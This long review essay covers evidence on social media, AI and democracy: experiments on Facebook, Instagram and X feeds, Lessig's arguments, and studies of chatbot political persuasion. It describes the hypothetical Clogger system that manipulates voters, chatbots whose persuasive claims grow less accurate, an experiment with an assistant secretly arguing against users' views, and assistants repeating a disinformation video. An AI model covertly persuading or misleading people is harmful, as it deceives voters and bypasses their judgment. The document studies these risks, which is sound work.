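*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) covered 496 articles on digital media and politics. Researchers often found benefits, such as more political participation and better access to information, in autocracies and new democracies. Harms such as growing polarisation, populism and distrust were more evident in established democracies.

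Stephan Lewandowsky, one of the reviewers, overstates the evidence when he says in the University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism* that in mature democracies social media "causes increased polarisation and decreased trust in institutions". Many of the articles reviewed report only correlations, which may arise because angry partisans spend more time online. Experiments can separate the two explanations, and the largest ones have mostly found little effect on polarisation.

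Before the 2020 American presidential election, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a series of experiments on both platforms. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a random 27 percent $150 each to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day, and the rest $25 each to stay off for one week, so that both groups experienced leaving.

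People who left participated less in politics, mainly because they did less online. Their polarisation, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy barely changed. Those who left Facebook seemed to know less about general news but may also have believed fewer false stories. They may have been slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump, although that result did not meet the standard of proof the researchers had set in advance.

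Other teams in the project changed what people saw. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists papers on ranking algorithms, reshared posts and like-minded sources. In the paper on like-minded sources, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from those sources by about a third, and users became no less polarised.

In the project's newest paper, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks and found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential advertisements went to the party's own supporters, and fundraising appeals were the most common kind.

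A finding of "no detectable effect" is consistent with effects large enough to decide a close election. A Cato Institute brief on the advertising study reports that an extra $1,000 bought at most 30 net votes, while earlier research put the figure for television at about 6. Joe Biden won Wisconsin in 2020 by fewer than 21,000 votes, a margin that an extra $700,000 of advertising there could have covered at the upper limit. The true effect may be close to zero, and each additional advertisement probably achieves less than the one before. Even so, a campaign manager who read the same null result could sensibly keep buying advertisements.

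During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 users of X, formerly Twitter. They reported in 2025 that showing people more or fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms changed their feelings towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya published the other experiment in 2026. They randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but switching it off did not move people back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This could help explain the weak results on Facebook, where the experiments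 mostly took something away from people who had used the platform for years.

### Why experiments on individuals can find so little

A deactivation experiment compares people who leave Facebook with people who stay, but both groups see the same candidates, watch the same television news and talk to friends who are still on Facebook. If Facebook has changed any of those things, the change affects both groups, and the comparison cannot detect it.

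Suppose social media has made politicians and journalists so much angrier that trust in elections has fallen by ten points among users and non-users alike. Using it lowers a person's trust by another point. Someone who quits regains only that one point, so even a perfectly run experiment would find an effect of one point, although the full effect on users is eleven. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing Facebook altogether could have broader "general equilibrium" effects on how people get information and what the media cover.

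Experiments can also exaggerate an advertisement's effect on a real election. An advertisement might win votes when only one party uses it but change nothing once the other party responds, and an experiment that showed people only the first party's advertisement would leave out that response.

The deactivation experiment measures only about five weeks of difference, because the comparison group also left Facebook for a week. Many participants had used Facebook for a decade, long enough to form friendships and opinions that five weeks away would not undo. The sample is also a limit, because Meta sent Facebook invitations to 10.6 million people and the main analysis covers fewer than 20,000. People who would not give up Facebook for $150 might have reacted very differently to losing it.

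Studies of whole regions capture some of what these experiments miss, such as news spreading from phone owners to other people. In the 3G study, the estimate based on lightning is so large that either news spread this way or the estimate is too high. The researchers calculated a persuasion rate, roughly the share of persuadable people who change their minds after receiving a message. In poorer countries, the rate would be an impossible 115 percent if only the owner got news from each phone. It would be 23 percent if five people did, which is conceivable in a village where neighbours watch videos together.

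But regional studies also miss effects shared by every region. If 3G led a national newspaper to become more hostile to the government, for example, readers in regions without 3G would see the change too. Dittmar's comparison of cities has a related problem. A city with a press may have grown by attracting people who would otherwise have moved to a city without one, in which case Europe as a whole gained less than his estimates suggest. He assumes that this did not happen and offers evidence for that assumption, but the comparison itself cannot prove it.

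Whole countries are even harder to compare, because there are fewer than 200 of them and many got smartphones within a few years of one another, during a period that also included a financial crisis and a pandemic. It therefore cannot be concluded from the experiments of 2020 that social media is harmless to democracy, or from democracy's global decline since 2012 that social media caused it. The better studies do show that new media can shift votes and trust by a few percentage points, sometimes more, in a direction that depends on what people see and who decides what they see.

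### How much of this applies to AI

The evidence on control applies to AI most directly. A few companies supply the chatbots most people use, so a government that wants to influence the chatbots' answers has few firms to pressure. Censoring the web is harder because its sources are scattered, and Guriev and colleagues note that few governments do it. People can also download AI models and run them on their own computers, much as a sixteenth-century reader could turn to a rival printer. Dittmar and Seabold's results suggest that it matters politically whether such alternatives survive.

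The same measurement problem applies to AI. An experiment on chatbot persuasion can show whether a conversation changes someone's vote, but not what happens to parties and newspapers once most voters have such conversations every day.

The record is much less useful for AI that does the work of officials, soldiers or voters, because every medium described here affected politics by changing what people thought and did. Nazi radio had to persuade Germans to join the party and inform on their neighbours. European governments lost support after 3G arrived, and that mattered because voters could remove them. If AI ran government offices and the police, an equally unpopular government could still have its orders carried out. If "digital twins" voted on citizens' behalf, as in the proposal Bullock and colleagues discuss, whoever controlled the twins could change an election result without changing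 anyone's mind. Mass armies and industrial labour, which made rulers depend on ordinary people, are closer precedents for that kind of change than any medium.

Even propaganda has depended on cooperative staff. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and took control of state television. But that evening its main news programme showed Boris Yeltsin standing on a tank and calling for resistance, because a reporter, Sergei Medvedev, had included the footage in his report and his superiors let it through. The plotters also depended on soldiers, who did not storm the parliament building where Yeltsin was based, and the coup collapsed within three days.

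## Lessig's argument that AI already overwhelms democratic judgment

The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig thinks AI was harming democracy years before the public could talk to a chatbot. Social media companies used it to choose what people saw, and the American government did little about the damage. He expects the government to fail again as AI improves, so he wants groups of citizens to take over some public decisions and discuss them where AI cannot manipulate them. Lessig made this argument in a 2024 talk, *How AI could hack democracy*, and in *Protected Democracy* (2025), an essay that first appeared in *The Digitalist Papers*.

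### Corporations and democracies as "analog AI"

Lessig borrows his starting point from the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman, who groups AI with states and corporations. In Schneier and Sanders's (2025) summary, AI is the latest in a long line of artificial "machines" that govern how people live. Lessig calls the older machines "analog AI", because people set up each institution with a goal and it adjusts its behaviour to reach that goal. In Battelle's interview *Why Can’t We Regulate the Internet Like We Regulate Real Space?*, he says a democracy's goal is to promote the public good and a corporation's is to maximise profit.

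Lessig thinks that when these goals conflict in America, corporations usually win because they help to fund elections, though people tend to assume that democracy will win because the state has police and prisons. His example is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman who argued in her first TikTok video that Congress should not act against TikTok before passing a privacy law for American companies. Lessig attributes such views to the technology industry's donations to Democrats.

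The example is weak. Ocasio-Cortez refuses money from corporate political committees, and Meta had paid a consulting firm to turn the public against its competitor TikTok.

The comparison between democracies and corporations also leaves out that a company can measure its profit every quarter, while citizens disagree about what the public good is. Democracy exists partly to settle that disagreement, so a slow legislature is not necessarily badly designed. Still, a company with a clear goal has an advantage over a parliament that must first agree on one.

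### Engagement and human weakness

In the 1990s many people expected that readers would pay a fraction of a cent for each web page. Processing such a payment cost far more than the payment was worth, so websites turned to advertising, and the longer they held people's attention, the more they earned. Lessig compares the result to processed food. He describes executives at Kraft who tried to sell healthier products, lost market share and then lost their jobs.

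For the same reason, Lessig doubts that well-meaning employees can fix social media. He represented Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents in 2021. He says the documents show engineers repeatedly proposing safer designs and managers overruling them to protect engagement.

In a 2023 podcast interview, AIPressRoom's *Lawrence Lessig on why AI and TikTok are causing a free speech crisis*, Lessig rejects the comparison technology companies often make between their algorithms and newspaper editors, who also decide what readers see. An editor who publishes something vile has at least made a judgment that others can hold against him. In 2017, however, ProPublica discovered that advertisers could aim Facebook advertisements at a category called "Jew haters", which software had generated without any employee writing it.

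Lessig's claim that AI can overwhelm democratic judgment without reaching AGI comes from Tristan Harris, a former Google designer who campaigns against addictive technology. Harris says people watch for the moment when AI surpasses human strengths, but its existing ability to overcome human weaknesses matters more. A program can keep a tired person scrolling at midnight without being more intelligent than that person.

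The podcast's host, Nilay Patel, disputed the assumption that anger engages people best, and pointed to Taylor Swift, who has enormous influence and mostly makes people feel good. Lessig answered that she spent years building her reputation, while platforms track engagement week to week. If he is right, the problem is partly that platforms focus on the short term, and companies that earned money over longer periods might promote better material.

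### Clogger

Social media algorithms affect elections as a side effect of selling advertisements. In June 2023, Lessig and Archon Fung, a political scientist at Harvard, imagined Clogger, a system designed to win elections. Their essay appeared in Scientific American as *How AI Could Take Over Elections*.

Clogger would write different messages for every voter and adjust them according to how each person responded. It would use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that has produced programs able to beat any human at chess. Its only objective would be its candidate's victory, so its messages would not need to be true or even political. Clogger might distract an opponent's supporters with sports news, or send them incontinence advertisements just when the opponent's messages arrive. It could also manipulate a voter's social media groups to make it seem that family and neighbours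 all backed its candidate.

If the Republicans used such a machine, the Democrats would need their own, which Fung and Lessig call Dogger. The party with the more effective machine would win, even if neither machine had conveyed a political view. Candidates would still give speeches and officials would count the votes honestly, but Fung and Lessig say a machine would have won the election. This would be the hollowed outcome, and it could happen while the government still depended on its citizens' work and taxes.

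The new president might carry out the party's programme, although it had little to do with why people voted. Or the president might follow whatever policies Clogger predicted would secure re-election. Seeking re-election is usually democratic because governments have to please voters to win, but a president with Clogger could manipulate them instead.

Clogger would face a technical obstacle that the essay does not discuss. Reinforcement learning needs feedback, and the secret ballot hides how each person voted. Clogger would have to learn from substitutes such as survey answers, donations and clicks, but someone who clicks on a message may still vote for the other side. American states do record whether each person voted, and campaigns can obtain those records, in some states during early voting. Clogger might therefore get better at keeping opposing voters at home than at changing their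 minds.

Two effective machines could also largely cancel each other out. If Clogger converts 3.5 percent of voters and Dogger converts 3 percent, Clogger's candidate gains a net 0.5 percent of voters, which changes the margin by one percentage point. That would decide a very close race, but in most elections the economy or the candidates' records would still matter more. Fung and Lessig's conclusion therefore holds only if the race is close or one machine is much better than its rival. Experiments on AI persuasion are needed to establish how many votes such a machine could change.

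Fung and Lessig doubt that campaigns would give up an effective tool voluntarily. They propose stronger privacy laws, which would deprive Clogger of data, and labels on machine-written messages. They also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech need not cover the output of machines. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies systems designed to influence how people vote as high-risk.

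In the podcast interview, Lessig suggested requiring every campaign treasurer to swear, under penalty of perjury, that the campaign had spent nothing on AI-generated content. He admitted this would not stop foreign governments. Campaigns now use AI so routinely that his rule would also ban a lot of harmless drafting and translation.

### Why Lessig doubts that Congress will act

Lessig told Battelle that governments could regulate platforms by taxing engagement. A user's first hour or so would be untaxed, and the tax would then rise steeply, so that a platform would lose money on people who stayed all evening. But he does not believe Congress can pass such laws, because its members depend on donors and the American system makes laws easy to block.

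Lessig was making his argument about donors before he became interested in AI. In the talk *We the People, and the Republic we must reclaim*, he said that candidates for Congress rely on a tiny percentage of citizens for their funding. An experiment by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman supports part of this. They worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told only some of the offices that the attendees were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the attendees were donors. Meetings don't guarantee donors a vote in their favor, but they let donors object to a bill before anyone else has heard of it.

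According to Recall's *Stanford ECON295/CS323 I 2024 I AI and Democracy, Lawrence Lessig* (2024), a summary of one of his lectures, Lessig thinks politicians attract small donations through "clown show behavior" that gets them noticed on social media and cable news. He therefore takes little comfort from the large sums many politicians now raise online from small donors, though this money ought to make them less dependent on rich ones. If he is right, the engagement business also shapes how politicians raise money.

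A federal law must pass the House and the Senate and usually needs the president's signature, and courts can still strike it down. An industry that wants to stop it has to succeed at only one of these stages. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls such a system a "vetocracy". Lessig accepts that companies cannot order the government about, but thinks they can stop it from doing almost anything. As an example, he cites the limited American response to 40 years of solid evidence on climate change.

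Congress passed the New Deal and the Voting Rights Act under the same constitution, so veto points alone cannot explain gridlock. They block more laws when the parties refuse to cooperate. If social media makes the parties more hostile, it also makes it harder for Congress to regulate social media.

Attempts to ban TikTok tested Lessig's pessimism. Montana banned the app in 2023, and he predicted that such cases would take five years to resolve, with courts blocking the laws in the meantime. A judge did block Montana's ban. But in April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law nine months later. President Trump then put off enforcing it for a year, until investors took over most of the American business.

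Congress and the courts can act quickly when the company is Chinese and the issue is national security. The law changed who owned TikTok but not its business model, which is roughly what Lessig's theory would predict.

American courts have since put pressure on the platforms in another way. *Olivier Sylvain Wants to Reclaim the Internet from Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that juries in New Mexico and California found Meta and Google liable in March 2026 for harm to young users. Lessig regards juries as an American form of citizens' assembly, because courts choose ordinary people at random, give them evidence from both sides and try to shield them from outside influence. The verdicts therefore support his remedy but weaken his claim that American institutions cannot respond.

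Tech Policy Press' *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech* calls the constitutional barrier to regulating speech "decidedly a feature", because both parties have been short-sighted about state power when they held it. Cochrane fears censorship for the same reason. An engagement tax would be easier to defend against this objection than a ban on false statements, since no official would have to judge what anyone said.

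### The broadcast era

Lessig contrasts today's public with that of the 1960s to the mid-1980s, when most Americans got their news from three television networks. In Center for Humane Technology's *They Don't Represent Us with Larry Lessig*, he says people in this period shared a "common set of facts". Cable television and the internet then gave people alternatives, and many stopped watching the news. Those who continued were mostly partisans, so broadcasters began to cater to them.

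Surveys don't show that the average American knew more in those years. The political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter found that factual knowledge of politics in 1989 was about the same as in the 1940s and 1950s, even though people had spent much longer at school. In 2007 the Pew Research Center repeated some of the 1989 questions and found little overall change. For example, 69 percent could name the vice president, compared with 74 percent in 1989. Gentzkow's research suggests that television lowered political knowledge.

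The distribution of knowledge did change. Markus Prior showed in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007) that when all three networks broadcast news at the same time, people who would have preferred a comedy watched the news anyway and learned something. With cable, they could watch the comedy instead. News enthusiasts learned more than before and everybody else learned less, so the gap in knowledge between them grew, which couldn't be seen from the average.

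The public in the broadcast era also seems to have used its limited knowledge sensibly. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined decades of opinion polls and found that collective opinion was stable and usually changed for understandable reasons. However, the three networks cannot account for all of this, because the polls began in the 1930s, before most homes had a television.

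Shared facts could also be false. In August 1964 the Johnson administration reported a second North Vietnamese attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. The attack almost certainly never happened, but the news media largely repeated the official account. Within days Congress authorized the president to use force in Vietnam, with only two senators opposed. A more divided press might have raised doubts earlier.

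But Lessig is right that the networks once had a power to limit falsehoods that nobody has now. On 5 November 2020, ABC, CBS and NBC cut away from a speech in which Trump falsely claimed that he was winning the election and that his opponents were stealing it. In 1970 that would have cut him off from most of the country, but by 2020 his supporters could watch elsewhere. Lessig cites polls from January 2021 in which about 70 percent of Republicans believed the election had been stolen.

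### Is the business model to blame for polarisation?

Advertising also funded the three networks, so advertising alone cannot be enough to polarise a country. A network that wanted a third of all viewers had good reason not to offend Democrats or Republicans. Once there were hundreds of channels, and later a separate feed for each user, a company could profit from a small, angry audience. Lessig's account is more convincing as a claim about advertising combined with many outlets and personal targeting.

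Even that version explains only part of the trend. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation had grown fastest among older Americans, who used the internet and social media least. They later compared 12 wealthy democracies over four decades and found that hostility between supporters of different parties grew fastest in the United States but fell in six countries, including Germany, Sweden and Britain, where people also used Facebook. This does not rule out an effect from social media, since hostility might have fallen further without it, but something else must account for much of the difference between countries.

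Polarization in American politics may have causes other than AI. After the civil rights laws of the 1960s, conservative white Southerners gradually left the Democratic Party, and each party became more uniform. Members of Congress were already voting further apart in the 1980s, before the web existed. Lessig told Battelle that the business model does not fully explain leaders who exploit AI for their own power, though he thinks that model made Donald Trump's style of politics profitable.

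Chatbots may also follow a different business model. Lessig noted in his Stanford lecture that ChatGPT relied on subscriptions, which could align OpenAI's incentives with users' interests better than advertising does. Unlike advertising, a flat subscription fee gives the company no direct reason to prolong conversations. However, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

### An American argument or a general one?

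Lessig often applies his conclusion to democracy everywhere. In *Conversation with Lawrence Lessig, Ching-Yi Liu and Isabel Hou*, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, he told Audrey Tang, then the minister, that AI would end democracy "in this election cycle". He also expected China to use Taiwan's January 2024 election to rehearse interfering in the American one. Taiwanese voters chose Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing openly opposed, and Persily found that AI fakes had surprisingly little effect on the American election. Lessig's prediction of a sudden collapse was wrong, though slower damage could still be occurring.

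The same conversation shows how much of his argument is about the United States. Tang described a Taiwanese law that requires Facebook to compensate anyone who loses money to a fake investment advertisement it left up after a warning. Meta soon became much more careful. Lessig replied that the United States had no comparable capacity to govern. He is "so envious" of Europeans because their governments can act, although he considers much of what those governments do stupid.

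Human weakness is the same everywhere, so people in Taiwan or Denmark can also fall for manipulation. Populists gained votes in Europe as 3G spread, including in countries where private donors matter far less than in America. But the case for moving decisions out of ordinary politics also assumes that ordinary politics cannot fix the problem. That assumption is false where a parliament can tax engagement or make platforms liable, and citizen assemblies are then one possible improvement among several.

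Removing veto points would create its own dangers, because a government that can quickly restrain Facebook may also be able to quickly restrain its critics. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and after Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in 2010, it could rewrite the constitution and put its allies in charge of regulating the media.

### Where Lessig and Schmidt agree

Lessig is known as a pessimist and Schmidt as an optimist, but they agree on several points. Both believe that democratic institutions must change and that citizens should deliberate more, and both blame algorithms that make conflict profitable. They also admire Taiwan's use of Polis and think AI could make deliberation cheaper. In 2023, Lessig's Harvard lab was acquiring an online deliberation platform that it planned to give away to schools, churches and local communities.

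Schmidt and Lessig disagree about scale. Schmidt hopes AI will let large numbers of people deliberate well, although the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds this more credible in some cases than in others. Lessig's priority is protecting deliberation, but the AI tools that interest him could weaken that protection. If software summarises the evidence and chooses which comments participants see, whoever controls it could influence the result from inside the protected space.

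Lessig and Schmidt disagree more deeply about Schmidt's premise that using AI is a human choice. Lessig thinks the American government has lost the ability to make such choices in the public interest. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Rethinking 'Checks and Balances' for the A.I. Age* (2024), he wants citizens to debate some issues "outside the legacy political process". Binding decisions by these citizens would transform the liberal order, whereas most of Schmidt's proposals would only improve it.

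The Knight First Amendment Institute considers this focus on random selection and deliberation too narrow because it neglects parties, unions and movements, the lasting groups through which people act together. Unlike an assembly, which disbands after deliberating, these groups keep up pressure for years.

Lessig's plan also depends on the institutions he has given up on. Only legislatures or voters can give an assembly binding power, and companies that would pay to block an engagement tax would also pay to block an assembly that might impose one. Lessig hopes that small successes will create public demand. About half of American states let citizens put laws on the ballot, so supporters could bypass a reluctant legislature. But they would have to win the vote in the unprotected environment he describes, and Tang told him that Californians already complained of manipulation in their ballot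 campaigns.

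## Experiments on political persuasion by AI

When Lessig and Fung imagined Clogger in 2023, nobody had good evidence of how many votes such a machine could change. Researchers have since had chatbots argue about politics with more than 100,000 people and measured how the participants' opinions changed. The chatbots were very persuasive in these experiments, but they seem to persuade far less in everyday use, mainly because people seldom discuss politics with them.

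### Reasons, manipulation and default answers

Suppose a voter asks an AI assistant about a plan to cap rents, and she changes her mind because the assistant gives her good evidence that she can check. Democracy depends on this kind of persuasion. Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes an ideal in which people yield only to the "unforced force of the better argument", and adds that this ideal requires reliable information about many positions.

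The assistant might instead invent a statistic or exploit her fear of losing her home. Either would be manipulation, because it would bypass her judgment. Or the assistant might make no argument and just summarise the plan in four sentences, leaving out the likely effect on new building. If millions of people get much the same summary, it could shift public opinion even though nobody set out to persuade anyone.

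Real cases can be hard to classify. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, how to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than city council member Nithya Raman. This was much like advice from a well-informed friend, since the voter had chosen the goal and asked for a strategy. But an assistant could give the same advice to every voter who shares that goal, far more people than a friend could advise.

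### How far chatbots move opinions

When Christopher Summerfield and colleagues reviewed AI's likely effects on democracy in 2024, most experiments had tested single written messages. Messages written by AI persuaded people about as well as those written by people.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The leading models of early 2025 moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the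 conversations' effect remained.

Opinions about presidential candidates moved much less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and a third of the effect remained after a month. The chatbots had more success with people who opposed their candidate than with existing supporters.

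In Canada and Poland, Lin's team moved opposing voters by about ten points before the 2025 national elections. The effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most people there had probably given psychedelics little thought, whereas Americans had spent nearly a decade forming an opinion of Trump.

Chatbots also outperform the methods campaigns already use. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a campaign video at persuading people that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Talking to a chatbot raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, and watching the video raised it by 13.5. However, the video lasted a minute at most and a typical conversation had seven turns,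 so people spent longer with the chatbot.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win £1,000. The chatbots still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They also outperformed professional canvassers at changing opinions and raising money for charity.

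These effects faded. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

Campaigns also need their supporters to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A chatbot might therefore help a party by getting its own voters to the polls even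 if it converts few opponents, although signing a petition online takes much less effort than voting.

### Why the chatbots persuade

Chatbots persuade mostly by making many factual claims. In the 2025 British experiments, instructing them to use facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to tell stories, appeal to a person's moral values or use any of the other techniques tested. In the contest with debaters, AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

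Tailoring arguments to each person, which was central to the idea of Clogger, added only about 0.4 points in the 2025 experiments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

Many of the claims chatbots make when persuading people are false. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments and rated 81 percent accurate. Accuracy fell as models became more persuasive. When the researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to rely on information, the accurate share of its claims dropped from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 16 points, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

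The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling a model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. In principle, then, developers could build a chatbot that was both accurate and persuasive.

Listeners give them little incentive to do so. In the experiments with debaters, people who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied, and they felt they had learned just as much. If someone changes her mind because of 37 claims made in 15 minutes, and can't tell which are true, she is responding to something that looks like evidence. That falls short of persuasion by reasons, even if the chatbot's operator never meant to deceive her.

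David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that an accurate argument can still mislead by omission.

### From a conversation to an election result

Suppose 3 percent of the people who talk to a campaign's chatbot switch from the opponent to the campaign's candidate. If the campaign reaches one voter in ten, 0.3 percent of all voters switch, which changes the margin by 0.6 percentage points. Biden won Wisconsin in 2020 by about that much, and reaching a tenth of the voters there would have taken about 330,000 conversations.

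Assuming that 3 percent of people would switch their vote is generous for a presidential race. The 2 to 3 points in the American experiment are average movements on a scale of support, and someone whose support for a candidate rises from 10 to 13 out of 100 still votes for the opponent. The assumption may be too low for a referendum on an unfamiliar subject. If 10 percent of people switched, reaching one voter in ten would change the margin by two points.

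Two opposing campaigns cancel each other out when reach multiplied by persuasiveness is equal on both sides. Reaching 10 percent of voters and converting 3 percent of them shifts the margin by 0.6 points, as does reaching 15 percent and converting 2 percent. If one campaign holds its conversations a month before the election and a third of the effect survives, its gain shrinks to 0.2 points. A rival that makes the same effort in the final days keeps nearly all of its 0.6 points, for a net gain of about 0.4.

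So persuasive AI helps a campaign most when its rival has a worse model, less money to reach people or scruples about using it. Money for computing may not be the main obstacle to getting a persuasive model. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers had a small open model write at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the effect of a much larger commercial model.

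### Persuasion in everyday use

All these experiments paid people to discuss an assigned political topic. The most important test without that arrangement is the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built their own AI assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

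The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

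The single open conversation changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed it by about one point, which could have been due to chance. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions detected a small effect from the hidden persuasion, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

The assistant rarely found an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. This happened even though the researchers had chosen a topic connected to jobs and money, and had added economic news and suggested questions after the first five weeks.

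The rarity of the arguments does not explain everything, because people whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more arguments but did not change their views more. A passing remark in a conversation about something else may be much weaker than a long argument. Users also rated the secretly persuasive assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

Other data confirm that people seldom raise politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, in which about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. About one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation. Interest does rise when people vote. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that the political share of conversations increased by about 20 percent in states that held primaries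 in May.

Persuasion by AI faces other obstacles in real campaigns. Voters hear from both sides, can close the chat, and may distrust the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) that ChatGPT was worse at correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased.

The effects could also be larger outside the laboratory. Most experiments tested one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas people talk to their own assistant for months and may come to trust it. Campaigns can text voters first instead of waiting for them to open a chatbot, and American campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle. Velez's team gave its assistant only a restrained instruction and did not train it to persuade. Among people who had an opening to discuss basic income in the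 day before the final survey, the effect was about three times the average. This comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that hidden persuasion might work better just before a vote.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

AI-generated fakes did not transform the elections of 2024. The best-known American case came in January, when a political consultant used a clone of Joe Biden's voice in calls urging thousands of people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Biden still won the primary. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, attributes the limited impact of AI that year to familiar obstacles: campaigns struggle to reach the people they want to persuade, and personal and social circumstances affect votes more than any message does.

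Campaigns used AI far more in the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 AI-generated advertisements with total spending of more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One advertisement showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. But these were mostly familiar attack advertisements that AI had made cheaper, and the amount spent on them does not measure how many votes they changed.

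Some campaigns also had chatbots talk to voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that such a chatbot may give false information or make promises its candidate does not support. A voter could then choose a candidate because of a policy the chatbot made up.

AI assistants not run by any campaign also spread falsehoods. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the video's claims. Voters who would have ignored an anonymous post might well believe the same story from an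 assistant they use at work.

The assistants did better with well-known falsehoods. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections in tests by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

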